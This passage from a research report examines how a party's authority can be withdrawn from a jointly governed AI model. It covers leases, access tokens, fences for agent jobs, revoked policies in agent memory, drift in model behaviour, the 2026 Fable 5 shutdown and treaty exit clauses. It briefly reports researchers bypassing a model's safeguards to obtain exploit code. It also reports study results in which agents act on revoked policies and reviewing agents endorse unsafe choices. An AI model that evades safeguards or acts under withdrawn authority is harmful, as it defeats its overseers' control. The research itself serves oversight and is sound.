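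The guarantee depends on the clocks. Gray and Cheriton point out that a fast server clock or a slow leaseholder clock is dangerous, because the lease may expire at the server while the holder is still using it. A slow server clock or a fast leaseholder clock only causes some extra renewals. The 5-second allowance covers ordinary clock errors, but not a clock that has failed completely.

Short outages do no harm if the copies renew early. A copy that tries to renew its 10-minute lease every 5 minutes always has at least 5 minutes left when an outage begins, so it can keep running through any outage shorter than that. A copy that waits until its lease expires might have to stop because of a ten-second fault at that moment. But early renewal adds traffic, and a copy that misses the notice will always have between 5 and 10 minutes left on the old rules.

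The share of the 105 lost hours that leases would save depends on how long each outage lasts. A party that is reachable 99.9% of the time is out of reach for about 9 hours a year. If those hours consist of two-minute interruptions, leases prevent all of the loss, but if they come as one long failure, a lease covers only the first 5 to 10 minutes and nearly all of the loss remains. Longer leases would help, but they would also delay every exit that a copy failed to receive. This is the CAP result with a time limit added, since a copy can't keep using a party's rules through an hour-long outage if that party is guaranteed that its exit will take effect within 10 minutes.

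Short leases are enough to save most of the checking. If a computer reads a file R times a second and its lease is good for t seconds, one check covers about 1 + Rt reads. The number of checks falls to

1 ÷ (1 + Rt)

of what it would be without leases. Gray and Cheriton measured 0.864 reads a second on one computer, so a 10-second lease reduces the checks to about 10%. They calculated that total traffic at the server would fall by 27%, to within 4.5% of what a permanent lease would achieve. These figures come from a single file system of the 1980s, but the formula is general. For a copy of the medical model that answers one patient a second, a 10-second lease would already remove 91% of the checks. The main reason to choose 10 minutes instead is to survive outages.

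Only permissions should lapse in this way. A copy should keep a ban until it receives a confirmed withdrawal, as with doubtful announcements of an exit. Otherwise, a network fault could expose patients' private information. Under this rule, a copy that has lost contact might enforce a departed party's ban for hours.

### Shorter lives for web certificates

The web uses expiry as a safeguard on a large scale. A website's certificate is a signed file that lets a browser check that it has reached the real site. The issuer can revoke the certificate, for example if someone steals the site's secret key, but a browser that never receives the revocation may accept the certificate until it expires. The CA/Browser Forum (2025), in which issuers and browser makers set common rules, decided to reduce the maximum lifetime in stages from 398 days to 47. DigiCert, one of the issuers, lists the date of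 each stage.

| Date of issue | Maximum lifetime |
|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days |
| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days |
| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days |

The current limit is 200 days. DigiCert sets its own maximum one day shorter at each stage, which leaves a margin for error like the 5 seconds in the lease example. The Forum is also reducing how long an issuer may rely on an earlier check that the applicant controls the site's address, from 398 days to 10.

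From 2029, a site that now renews its certificate once or twice a year will have to do so about eight times a year. That is only practical if software handles the renewals, and the same would be true of leases on a model's rules. A 47-day term is shorter than the notice periods in many treaties, but it is far too long for a hospital group to wait after discovering that the model is misreading its drug list.

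### When old rules meet new material

Even a delay of a few minutes can do real damage if people act on a withdrawal before every copy has received it. *Zanzibar* (Pang, Caceres et al., 2019) describes the system Google uses to decide who may see what in services such as Calendar, Drive and YouTube, and calls this fault the "new enemy" problem. In one example, Alice removes Bob from a document's access list and then asks Charlie to add new text. If a server still has the old list, Bob can read the new text. In another, Alice removes Bob from a folder before Charlie moves new documents into it, and Bob can see them if a server ignores the order of the two changes.

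Bob could already read the old text, so a few more seconds of access to it make little difference. Access to the new text is more serious because Alice waited until Bob was off the list before having it added. Similarly, a doctor who knows that the hospital group left at 10:00 might add psychiatric notes to a patient's file at 10:02, assuming the model can no longer use the file. A copy of the model with a lease until 10:08 could then discuss those notes, even though the permission ended before they were written.

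To avoid the fault, Google has applications store a small token, called a zookie, with each new version of a document. The token contains a time later than any change to the access list that came before that version, and a server may use any access list at least as recent as the token. Pang and colleagues rejected having servers look up the latest access list every time, because this would require slow communication between distant data centres and make the service less available. In the medical example, the psychiatric notes would carry a token for 10:02. A copy whose rules dated from 9:58 would have to fetch newer ones or decline to use the notes, although it could still discuss last week's blood test until its lease ended.

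This protection added little delay. Requests to check access with tokens more than 10 seconds old were about 100 times as common as those with newer tokens, so Zanzibar's servers could answer the great majority from nearby data. Half of these older-token checks took no more than about 3 milliseconds, even at the busiest times. Zanzibar stored over 2 trillion access rules, handled more than 10 million requests a second, and was available more than 99.999% of the time over three years. Five main computers stored the rules and voted on changes, and other computers around the world held further copies.

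A jointly governed model would be a much smaller system, so scale is unlikely to be the obstacle. It would be harder to make every application store a token with everything it saves. If a patient pastes a doctor's letter into the chat, the text has no token, and the copy cannot determine whether the letter predates the hospital group's withdrawal.

### Jobs that outlive the authority behind them

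Leases and tokens control which rules a copy uses when it acts, but jobs an agent has already started can continue without it. If a lease ends at 10:10:05, the copy can't order anything under the hospital group's authority at 10:11. The lease's expiry doesn't cancel an order the copy placed in another company's queue at 10:09.

In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) designed a protocol for withdrawing an agent's authority while its work is under way. In their first example, an agent working under one party's authority has put a message in a queue and made a reservation with an outside provider. The operator cancels the task and receives a confirmation, revokes the agent's access token, and sees the agent's program end. Everything appears to have stopped, but the queue had already accepted the message, so another program can still pick it up and complete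 the reservation.

| What the operator sees | What it establishes | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| A provider confirms a cancellation | The provider received the request and may have tried to stop the task | Work already passed on to others can finish |
| An issuer revokes an access token | The issuer no longer accepts that token | Tokens derived from it and jobs already accepted can go ahead |
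| The agent's program ends | One program has stopped | Timers, queues and remote tasks can continue |
| Every provider reports that it has no work left | Each provider had none when it looked | A message on its way between two providers can arrive |

The protocol begins with what Zhu and Wang call a cut. A central ledger records each party's authority under a numbered period, or epoch. If the hospital group's authority is in epoch 7 when it leaves, the ledger closes epoch 7, and from then on nobody can issue or extend authority under it. The cut alone does not stop jobs that already carry authority from epoch 7.

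Operators place a fence at every point where a job could have a lasting effect, such as a laboratory's booking system. Once a fence receives notice of the withdrawal, it rejects every request that relies on the old authority, epoch 7. Operators don't have to find and stop each job, because a job that relies on that authority can't get past a fence. Notice takes time to travel, so the fences take effect at slightly different times. The provider must issue a signed receipt for each request that relied on the old authority and got through before the fence took effect.

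The protocol then accounts for every message in transit between systems. Each message has its own identity, and the ledger must record whether its destination accepted it, a fence rejected it, or it expired. Counting messages would not be enough, because one lost message and one duplicate would leave the total unchanged.

At the end, a verifier gives one of three verdicts. The withdrawn authority is "quiescent" if every fence is in place and the verifier can account for every job and message, "not quiescent" if the verifier finds work that could still go ahead, and "indeterminate" if evidence is missing. A provider that doesn't reply never counts as having stopped, however long the operator waits.

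### Keeping the jobs that another party still supports

Some of the jobs should continue, because another party's authority may still support them. Zhu and Wang's system therefore records every minimal combination of authorities that would be enough for a job, and which combination the job is using. A job for which either A or B is enough has two combinations, {A} and {B}, while a job that needs both has only {A, B}.

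A job that was using A's authority can continue under B's only through a step called rebinding. The system checks that B's authority is current and sufficient, then switches the job over in a single operation that leaves its task and permitted effects unchanged. Without this step, the job would still be acting on a permission that A had withdrawn.

Suppose the hospital group leaves while the medical model is arranging 40 laboratory tests under the group's authority, and the regulator runs a screening programme that could authorise some of them.

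| State of the booking | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The laboratory accepted it before the cut | 12 | Stands, with a receipt |
| The laboratory accepted it after the cut but before its fence took effect | 3 | Stands, with a receipt |
| Still queued, with only the hospital group's authority | 15 | The fence rejects it |
| Still queued, and needs both the hospital group and the regulator | 4 | The fence rejects it |
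| Still queued, and the regulator's authority is enough | 6 | Goes ahead after rebinding |

The hospital group might object to the three bookings that the laboratory accepted after the group had left. Faster communication would make such cases rarer, but the laboratory can't act on a withdrawal before news of it arrives. The protocol does not reverse the three bookings or the 12 earlier ones. Somebody with current authority would have to decide to cancel them.

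Zhu and Wang tested their program on 17 scripted cases. The most informative were those in which a worker program had already scheduled an action when the operator intervened. The late action went through in both cases with only a cancellation, even though the worker had confirmed the cancellation. It also went through in the one case with a cut but no fence. With both a cut and a fence, the system rejected the action both times, and also rejected it after a restart and when a second program was working from an outdated view of the ledger. In the test of rebinding, the job continued only under B's current authority. The system refused a job that needed authority from both A and B but came with only B's.

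A second program, written separately to check the records, agreed with all 17 results and rejected all 44 records that the researchers had altered to hide a violation. This is good evidence that the first program follows its design and that the fence is what stops a late action. But it is weak evidence about real services, because the test used no outside provider and its "effects" were entries in a local file.

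The mathematical proofs cover far more situations than the 17 tests, but they rest on eleven assumptions. Nine are needed to ensure that the verifier never wrongly certifies that an authority has ended. The most demanding of these are that the operators have a complete list of the systems through which a job could take effect, that each system has a reliable fence, and that every job carries an accurate record of the authorities behind it. The other two, which concern whether the process ever finishes, are that every provider eventually responds and that every message reaches some final state.

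If a provider has no fence and no way to show what is pending, the verdict must remain indeterminate. Zhu and Wang show that no method can do better in that case, because two situations can look identical from outside even though only one has a late action waiting. The copy in G2 was in a similar position. A provider that can never be reached can also delay the certificate for ever, but the party's authority still ends immediately at the ledger and at every fence that has received notice of the withdrawal.

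A medical model that can use only one laboratory's booking system and one messaging service could probably meet these assumptions, but an agent with free access to the web almost certainly could not, because nobody could list every place where its work might take effect. Parties that want a clean exit therefore have a reason to limit the model's tools before they join.

### Memories that bring back a revoked rule

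Zhu and Wang's certificate doesn't cover information that an agent has already seen. Many agents have memory systems that store facts from earlier work and return the ones that seem relevant to a new task. When a fact goes out of date, many of these systems mark it as invalid but keep it so that people can audit what happened. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) investigated whether the mark stops an agent from receiving the fact and acting on it.

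Researchers loaded five memory systems with a revoked policy and its replacement. In one scenario, the old policy allowed staff to send personal data to outside vendors and the new one prohibited it. An agent then received an ordinary request, retrieved records from memory, and chose between a safe action and an unsafe one that only the old policy allowed. The researchers used nine scenarios and nine language models, and ran ten trials of each pair.

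Graphiti with its normal settings and mem0 with its default filter switched off both returned the revoked policy in all 81 pairs of scenario and model, and always ranked it above the replacement. The filter is on by default, so this is not how mem0 would normally behave. Across the two set-ups, the agents chose the unsafe action in 699 of 1,620 trials.

| Protection | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|
| None | 43.1% |
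| Instruction to disregard outdated facts | 37.2% |
| Check on the agent's chosen action | 18.1% |
| Filter that withholds records marked as revoked | 0% |

The instruction achieved little because the agent received only the text of each policy, without the mark showing which one was old, so this failure differs from relapse. Rates for individual models ranged from 15.0% for Grok-4-Fast to 60.0% for Gemini-2.5-Flash, with GPT-5.5 at 33.3%, and were not clearly related to the models' general ability. None of the nine models is among the newest, but a newer one would lack the same information.

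An explicit rule in the system prompt may offer some protection. Agents chose the unsafe action in 12.9% of trials in the five scenarios where the prompt prohibited it, and in 81.0% of trials in the other four. The scenarios also differed in other ways, and a model might have refused some of the prohibited actions without the rule, so the whole difference can't be attributed to it.

The filter's perfect score depends on someone marking the record correctly. Shen and colleagues also described the policy change in ordinary prose and left each system to work out that the old policy no longer applied. Graphiti marked the old policy as revoked in four of the nine scenarios and Zep in six, while mem0, langmem and cognee never did. Zep also does not expose the mark to the applications that use it, so they cannot filter by it. After an exit, an administrator should mark or delete the departed party's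 records directly rather than rely on the memory system to infer the change from a message.

Even when a revoked policy is correctly marked, a saved decision based on it can lead later agents to act unsafely. The researchers took runs in which an agent had acted on the revoked policy and saved its decision in Graphiti as a new record. With the filter on, the next agent chose the unsafe action in 71.6% of runs, and an agent two steps later did so in 83.1%. The filter had removed the old policy, but the decision based on it looked like a current fact. When the researchers let Graphiti's usual process decide what to keep, only 22 of 358 such decisions remained as active records, and the unsafe rate with the filter was between 7.5% and 12.8%. The risk is therefore much greater for applications that deliberately log their agents' decisions. Doyle's truth maintenance system would have avoided this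 error by dropping the decision along with the policy.

A second agent adds little protection if it reads the same memory as the first. When the first agent had chosen the unsafe action, a reviewing agent given a separately worded question made the same choice in 341 of 354 runs. Even when the first agent saved nothing, the reviewer agreed with it 81.7% of the time. Unsafe choices disappeared when the filter applied to every agent's reading, so protecting only the agent that acts is not enough.

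Shen and colleagues also built a guard for cases where no record is marked. It compares the retrieved facts and, if two contradict each other, withholds the older one. On mem0 this eliminated unsafe actions, but on Zep it reduced them only from 364 to 315 in 810 trials. The guard also needs reliable dates. An early version estimated a record's age from its place in the search results, withheld the current policy, and raised the unsafe rate from 0% to 100% on one system.

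In all of these tests, the revoked policy had a replacement that contradicted it. A party that leaves a shared arrangement may not provide a replacement. The guard would then have no contradiction to detect, and the departed party's old permission could be the only record the memory returned on the subject.

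## What happens to people who rely on a model when a provider or government withdraws it?

Researchers can test queues and memory systems in a laboratory, but they can observe how withdrawal affects people only by studying models the public already uses. Companies regularly change or retire the models they sell, and in June 2026 the United States government forced one company to take its two most advanced models offline. In each case a single actor changed or removed the whole model, so none of these events was an exit from a jointly governed model. Users of a jointly governed model would be in a similar position, however, because someone else would decide when the model they depend on changes.

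Users can lose access to a model or keep access to one that behaves differently. They notice a loss of access at once and can look for a replacement, but they may rely on a changed model for months without knowing it has changed.

### One audit, repeated over 13 months

Since 2023, New York City has required employers to commission an independent bias audit of the AI tools they use in hiring, and the result counts as evidence for up to a year. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) investigated whether an audit result stays true for that long.

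In Facchini's test, a language model screened start-ups for an investment fund. It read a business pitch and a founder's profile, then decided whether to invest and how many euros to put in. The founder's name varied to suggest a gender and one of six origins, and the university was either elite, such as Harvard, or less prestigious, such as the University of Utah. This gave 216 profiles, and each model judged every profile 25 times. Facchini tested four models in September 2025 and six in September 2026. Five weeks later, six models judged the original pitch and five new ones, which brought the total to 248,400 calls.

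On the original pitch, graduates of elite universities received more money in all 16 runs, across models from five providers. The preference also held in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and pitch in the last wave, and all three exceptions came from GPT-5.6 Sol. Facchini does not claim that the preference is unfair, since an elite degree might predict success. He used it as a large, common trait to follow over time.

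The preference lasted, but three of the four models tested in 2025 had been withdrawn by 1 June 2026. Google shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash, the French company Mistral retired Mistral Large 2411, and Together AI removed the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.1 from the hosting service Facchini had used. Only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under its old name, and OpenAI has since announced that it will shut down that model in January 2027.

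### The same name, with different behaviour

A provider can keep the same model behind a name but change how it runs, for example by altering the safety filters, the default settings or the computers. Facchini calls this version drift. GPT-4.1 allowed a direct test of it, because the prompts sent in 2025 and 2026 were exactly the same.

Facchini measured each preference as

d = (average amount for one group − average amount for the other) ÷ standard deviation of the amounts

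The advantage of an elite education fell from d = 0.47 to 0.37 over the year, or from about €17,000 to €13,000 per founder. Founders with French names lost their advantage of 0.30 over white Americans. The penalty for having studied in China rather than the United States shrank by 60%, and the penalty for having studied in Britain shrank by 79%.

Some of this could be noise. However, five weeks after the second test, the elite advantage was 0.38 and the French one 0.07, so both had changed at least four times as much over the year as over the five weeks. For women and for Latinx and Kurdish names, the two changes were similar in size. Taken together, the nine preferences shifted by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.005), but none passed the strictest test alone. There is therefore good evidence that the overall pattern changed, but much weaker evidence about which preferences changed.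 The software used in 2025 also did not record which model had answered, so Facchini cannot rule out that OpenAI had changed the model behind the name without announcing it.

Behaviour may change much faster than this. Claude Fable 5.1's preference for elite graduates rose from 0.71 to 0.88 in five weeks, though every response carried the same model name. Facchini ran each model only twice on this pitch in 2026, so the rise might have been a temporary fluctuation. GPT-5.6 Sol's preference halved over the same five weeks, from 0.34 to 0.17, but it had already swung from 0.27 to 0.42 within a single run. Facchini attributes this to instability rather than drift, which means such a model is hard to predict even if nobody changes it.

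### A different model in the same job

In product drift, the provider removes or replaces the model behind a name. Customers notice a removal because their requests fail, but after a replacement everything appears to work. Since 8 October 2026, for example, Google has sent requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google recorded this in its changelog, but the responses do not show it. The elite preference was 0.41 in Gemini 3.7 Flash and 0.61 in Gemini 3.8 Flash, so a fund that never edited its software might have started getting noticeably more biased advice.

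Facchini also compared each of the four original models with the replacement its provider offered a year later. The gap in the table is how much more money the average elite graduate received, counting a refusal as zero.

| Provider | Gap, older model | d | Gap, successor | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | €12,966 | 0.37 | €24,987 | 0.34 |
| Google | €32,141 | 0.42 | €21,051 | 0.41 |
| DeepSeek | €31,421 | 0.24 | €75,055 | 0.77 |
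| Mistral | €24,084 | 0.23 | €19,691 | 0.51 |

The overall pattern of preferences differed between the two models in every pair. The two measures of the elite preference, the gap and d, can change in opposite directions because d is the gap divided by the standard deviation. Mistral's gap shrank from 24,084 to 19,691, but its d rose from 0.23 to 0.50 because the standard deviation fell from about 106,000 to about 39,000. Only the OpenAI models were tested on the same day, and the difference in their elite gaps was not significant after correction for the number of comparisons. For the other three providers, a year passed between the two tests, so one cannot separate the effect of the new model from that of time.

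DeepSeek's newer model is the most troubling case. The share of elite graduates who were funded rose from about 62% under the older model to about 91% under the new one, while the share for other founders barely changed, from about 56% to 57%. Among funded founders, however, the elite advantage in investment size fell from €30,435 to €9,403. An auditor who still checked only investment size would have concluded that the bias had shrunk by two thirds and missed that it had moved to the decision about whom to fund.

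The same thing could happen with a jointly governed medical model. The patients' association might confirm every month that the model never passes records to insurers, while a successor model starts mentioning patients' illnesses in letters about other matters.

### How much warning customers get

Facchini also read the policies, documentation and contracts of the five providers and Together AI, as they stood in late October 2026. The promised notice before a model's retirement ranged from none to six months.

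| Company | Minimum notice promised for standard models | Notice given in practice |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months for GPT-4.1 |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months for Mistral Large 2411 |
| Anthropic | 60 days | No retirement among the models tested |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks | Only a removal date found for DeepSeek-V3.1 |
| Google | None | 3.5 months for Gemini 2.0 Flash |

Facchini could compare promised notice with actual notice for only two companies, OpenAI and Mistral, and both gave half of what they had promised. OpenAI's policy allows a shorter period for safety or compliance reasons, but the company did not give a reason for shortening it in this case. Google, which had promised no notice, gave slightly more than either. These cases suggest that customers should not rely on such promises, though two cases are far too few to show that the promises are worthless.

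The promises also have little legal force. They appear in documentation that the company can edit at any time. The contracts let customers leave, but none guarantees that a particular model will stay stable or that the company will announce changes to it. The big companies' notice periods would give a developer enough time to test a replacement, but all are shorter than the year for which New York accepts an audit.

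Notice periods apply to a model's retirement, so they don't protect users from version drift. OpenAI acknowledges that it changes its infrastructure a few times a year and that this can alter a model's output, but it does not publish the dates. Four of the six companies offer fixed versions of their models. Only Anthropic promises without qualification that the model behind a fixed name will stay the same, but this promise does not cover infrastructure, request routing, safety filters or default settings.

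### Evidence that expires unnoticed

Facchini's explanation is that a whole class of models trained on similar data can share a bias, while the evidence for it describes one model on one date. When the provider changes the model, the bias persists but the evidence is out of date, and nothing in the audit report or the model's answers shows this. The theory fits the results well, but Facchini developed it after seeing the data from the first two waves, so those waves are not an independent test of it.

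Suppose the hospital group, the regulator and the patients' association each agreed to join after seeing how the medical model handled 1,000 test questions. If the company that runs the model then adjusts a safety filter, the parties are still bound by the arrangement and all its rules are still in place, but they have never examined how the adjusted model behaves. The company can make this change without being a governing party.

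Drift also makes the effect of an exit harder to measure. If the tests before and after the exit are months apart, the disruption D will include whatever the provider changed in between. Suppose 120 of the 1,000 answers differ, but 70 would have differed anyway because of a new filter. The parties would then blame the hospital group for changes it did not cause. Running the model twice in one afternoon measures random variation but does not detect drift. It would be better to test the old and new rules on the same day, as Facchini did with the two OpenAI models. This requires keeping a copy of the old rules for testing after their owner has left.

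The problem mostly disappears if the parties hold the weights and run the model themselves, because the model then changes only when they decide to change it. If they contribute rules to a model that runs on someone else's computers, they are in the same position as the investment fund.

### The shutdown of June 2026

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI that stated it created no mandatory licensing of new models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department forced two models off the market. Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that, as of October, the administration had still not published its framework for such models, so outsiders did not know which models it covered.

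The two models were Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June and barred all foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they were and even if they worked for Anthropic. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Spencer Fane, says Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

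The order did not apply to American citizens, but they also lost access. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it had to cut off everyone to comply. In the terms used for jointly governed models, Americans' access had surviving support, but the system had no record that distinguished them from other users. If the hospital group left the medical model and the operators could not tell its patients from anyone else's, they might have to stop discussing test results with every patient. How far a withdrawal reaches depends on the distinctions the system can make at the time, regardless of what the departing party intended.

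Users of Anthropic's chat service, coding tool and developer platform lost Fable 5 at once, as did customers who reached it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* argues that the order also made Anthropic cut allied governments off from a model important to their security, which Washington insists no supplier should be able to do to the United States.

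The damage was limited because Anthropic's other models kept running, so most users could switch to an older one, though they would have to retest for differences in its behaviour. The withdrawn models had also been available for only three days, so few businesses can have come to depend on them. Shutting down a model that hospitals had used for a year would probably do far more harm, but the June case is weak evidence of how much.

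The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code exploiting one. Anthropic tested several other models and reported that weaker ones could find the same vulnerabilities. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the dispute, but outside lawyers also criticised the procedure. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes a secret letter, sent without warning, that in effect withdrew a technology worldwide.

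The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 was available again around the world by 1 July (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Uncertainty continued after access returned, and the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* criticizes the two sides for negotiating the settlement privately and leaving the next company without clear guidance.

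That uncertainty had already affected another company's customers. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, and the administration approved a broad launch about two weeks later. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Conner's critical account for the Center for American Progress, an advocacy group, describes the June order as an implicit threat behind such requests. Conner nevertheless accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a model, and that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. For anyone planning to build on a new model, the abrupt withdrawal of one model makes others less predictable too.

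### The model that came back

Fable 5 returned with a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks the technique from the Amazon report in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. When it blocks a request, the user receives a notice and the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead.

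The weights were the same, so Facchini counts the redeployment as a documented case of version drift. A programmer who tested Fable 5 on 10 June and resumed work on 1 July was using the same model under the same name, but some requests that had worked before would now go to a different model. Anthropic announced this drift and told users whenever it affected them, so it was easy to detect, unlike the changes in GPT-4.1, which somebody found only by repeating 5,400 calls.

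Access also came back in stages. Some US organisations regained Mythos 5 after the government approved their access on 26 June, while Anthropic was still negotiating access for its other partners, including foreign ones. Subscribers on most plans could use up to half their weekly allowance on Fable 5 until 7 July and needed separate credits after that. Customers of the big cloud companies waited longer than Anthropic's direct customers.

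A party that leaves a shared arrangement and later returns might cause something similar. Even if the hospital group restored every rule word for word, the operators might have added a filter to cover the gap while it was gone. The parties would need to test the model again when the group returned, rather than reuse earlier results.

### When users want the old model back

In the best-known retirement of a consumer model, OpenAI removed GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model until then, from the menu on the day it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. People could still use ChatGPT, and the new model did better on most tests, but many users protested that they had lost a familiar tone, a writing partner or, for some, something close to a friend. Within days, OpenAI let paying subscribers use GPT-4o again. It later made its newer models warmer and added settings for their style.

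If answers are sorted only by kind, the measure D could have missed almost all of this change, because two models that give the same advice in very different tones would count as identical. This may matter little for a spending limit but a great deal for a medical model, since a patient who finds the new tone cold may stop asking questions. Parties who want to know how an exit affects users would have to ask them as well as count the changed answers.

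After the protests, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised plenty of notice before any future removal of GPT-4o. In late January 2026, the company announced that it would remove the model from ChatGPT on 13 February, giving its remaining users about two weeks' notice.

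## What does the practice of leaving treaties show?

A state that leaves a treaty usually has to give the other parties six or twelve months' notice and keep obeying the treaty until the notice period ends, whereas OpenAI gave GPT-4o's remaining users two weeks' notice. States resemble governing parties more closely than a software company's customers do, because states write shared rules by agreement and often keep a right to leave. They have used that right hundreds of times, so researchers can measure how often parties leave, what they lose by leaving and whether the treaty survives. This is better evidence of how parties behave than of how a model would.

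### Leaving a treaty that has no exit clause

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets the general rules. Helfer explains in *Terminating Treaties* that Article 54 lets a state leave in whatever way the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties consent. If the treaty has no exit clause, Article 56 presumes that no state may leave. A state can overcome this presumption by showing that the parties meant to allow exit or that the nature of the treaty implies it, and it must then give at least twelve months' notice.

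Article 56 was a compromise. Gerald Fitzmaurice, reporting in 1957 to the United Nations commission that prepared the Convention, presumed that a treaty that didn't mention withdrawal was permanent, with exceptions for alliances and commercial treaties. Humphrey Waldock preferred to sort treaties by type, so that states could leave an agreement on trade or technical cooperation, but not one that fixed a border, made peace or provided for disarmament. The final text refers to the treaty's "nature" without defining the term, and lawyers have argued about its meaning ever since. If the parties governing an AI model forgot to write an exit clause, they would probably have the same argument. A shared spending limit looks like a commercial deal, while a ban on passing patients' secrets to insurers looks more like a human rights treaty.

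North Korea tested the presumption in 1997, when it tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no exit clause. The UN Human Rights Committee concluded that the omission was deliberate, since a protocol to the covenant does allow withdrawal. It also reasoned that the rights belonged to the people living in the country, so a change of government could not take them away. The UN Secretary-General relied on Article 54 instead and held that North Korea needed every other party's consent, which Denmark refused. In 2000 North Korea sent the Committee its overdue report, apparently accepting that it was still a party.

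The Committee's reasoning poses a problem for revocable consent. The patients' association wrote the ban on sharing records, but patients benefit from it, so one could argue that the association may give up its seat but not its members' protection. Treaty law does not settle this question for private bodies, so the parties would have to decide it when they draft their agreement.

Articles 65 to 68 set the procedure for a state that relies on the Convention to leave a treaty. The state must notify the others in writing, through an official with authority to make treaties. The others normally have at least three months to object, and either side can take an unresolved dispute to conciliation. The state may withdraw its notice before it takes effect. These rules are a sensible way to settle who may announce a withdrawal and when it counts, a problem that small models handle badly.

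A state that leaves a treaty must normally leave all of it, not just the articles it dislikes. The treaty usually continues for everyone else, even if few parties remain. But some treaties set a minimum number of parties. The Convention on the Political Rights of Women, for example, would end if a state withdrew and left fewer than six.

Article 70 releases a departing state from having to perform the treaty in the future, but it preserves any right, obligation or legal situation that the treaty created before the exit. States also stay responsible for earlier breaches. After Trinidad and Tobago left the American Convention on Human Rights, the Inter-American Commission held that it could still hear complaints about what the state had done as a member, even if the effects appeared later. In the medical example, the laboratory bookings the model made before the hospital group left would stand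 for the same reason.

Under Article 43, a state that leaves a treaty must still obey any duty in it that also binds the state under other international law, such as custom. For example, a state that left a treaty against torture would still have to obey the customary ban on torture, so the ban would keep some legal support after the state withdrew its consent to the treaty.

### Immediate, delayed and conditional exit

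Most treaties have an exit clause, and Helfer sorts these clauses into five types. A clause may let a state leave at any time, only after a fixed number of years, only at fixed intervals, or only on a particular occasion, or it may remove the state automatically when it joins a later agreement. Even states that may leave at any time usually have to give notice, most often of twelve or six months. States sometimes try to leave immediately. The United States, for example, claimed to leave a protocol on consular disputes with immediate effect, although Article 56 required a year's notice.

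*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) compares several exit clauses as models for a future AI treaty. The table lists some of them along with the clause Helfer describes in the Geneva Conventions, which protect people in war.

| Treaty | Notice | Condition or consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | 3 months | The state must cite extraordinary events |
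| START, on US and Soviet nuclear arms | 6 months | The state must cite extraordinary events |
| Paris Agreement, on climate | 1 year | No notice during the first three years |
| Geneva Conventions | 1 year | A state at war stays bound until peace and the release of protected people |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 12 months | Extraordinary events; a state at war stays bound until the conflict ends |
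| Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 | 2 years | One state's notice ends the treaty for everyone |

A notice period makes it harder for a state to leave a treaty opportunistically, because its duties continue in full until the period ends. The period also gives the other parties time to prepare and the departing state time to change its mind.

The condition in the Geneva Conventions does more, because it blocks exit when a government would most want to leave and prisoners most need protection. The parties to the medical model could copy it for a few rules, for instance by agreeing that nobody may withdraw a ban on disclosing records while an investigation into a leak is open.

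Requiring "extraordinary events" restricts states much less, because each state generally judges for itself whether such events have occurred. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 under such a clause, citing the threat of missile attacks by terrorists and rogue states. North Korea used a similar clause to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 2003, and many of the other members still do not recognise its exit. A duty to give reasons makes a state explain itself in public, but it can leave the parties disagreeing about who is still a member. For a model that has to work out its net rules, that disagreement would be worse than an exit that every party accepts.

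Many investment treaties protect people who relied on the old rules by continuing to cover investments made before a country's exit for another ten, fifteen or twenty years. A similar clause for the medical model would let existing patients keep the privacy rules under which they first used it, while new patients got the new ones. That would be fair, but the operators would have to run two sets of rules and track which set applied to each patient.

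Helfer regards exit clauses as a way to manage risk. Easy exit makes cautious states more willing to join and to accept deeper commitments, but it makes the remaining members less willing to invest in an arrangement that others may abandon. States balance these effects differently depending on the subject of the agreement. In a random sample of 142 agreements, 60% had an exit clause. Nearly all the human rights agreements had one, but fewer than half of the security agreements did.

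### How often states leave, and what it costs them

Schmidt (2023), in *Damaged Relations*, studied what happens to cooperation after a state leaves a treaty. Across 2,579 multilateral treaties registered with the UN, Schmidt counted 74,255 ratifications between 1945 and 2010 and only 572 unilateral exits, in which one state left while others remained bound. That is about one exit for every 130 ratifications.

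Helfer reports an earlier count of 1,546 withdrawals among 5,416 multilateral agreements between 1945 and 2004. This count is higher than Schmidt's partly because Schmidt excluded withdrawals that states had coordinated, for example to replace an old treaty with a new one. All 1,546 withdrawals were from 191 agreements, an average of about eight each, so most of the agreements lost no members in that period.

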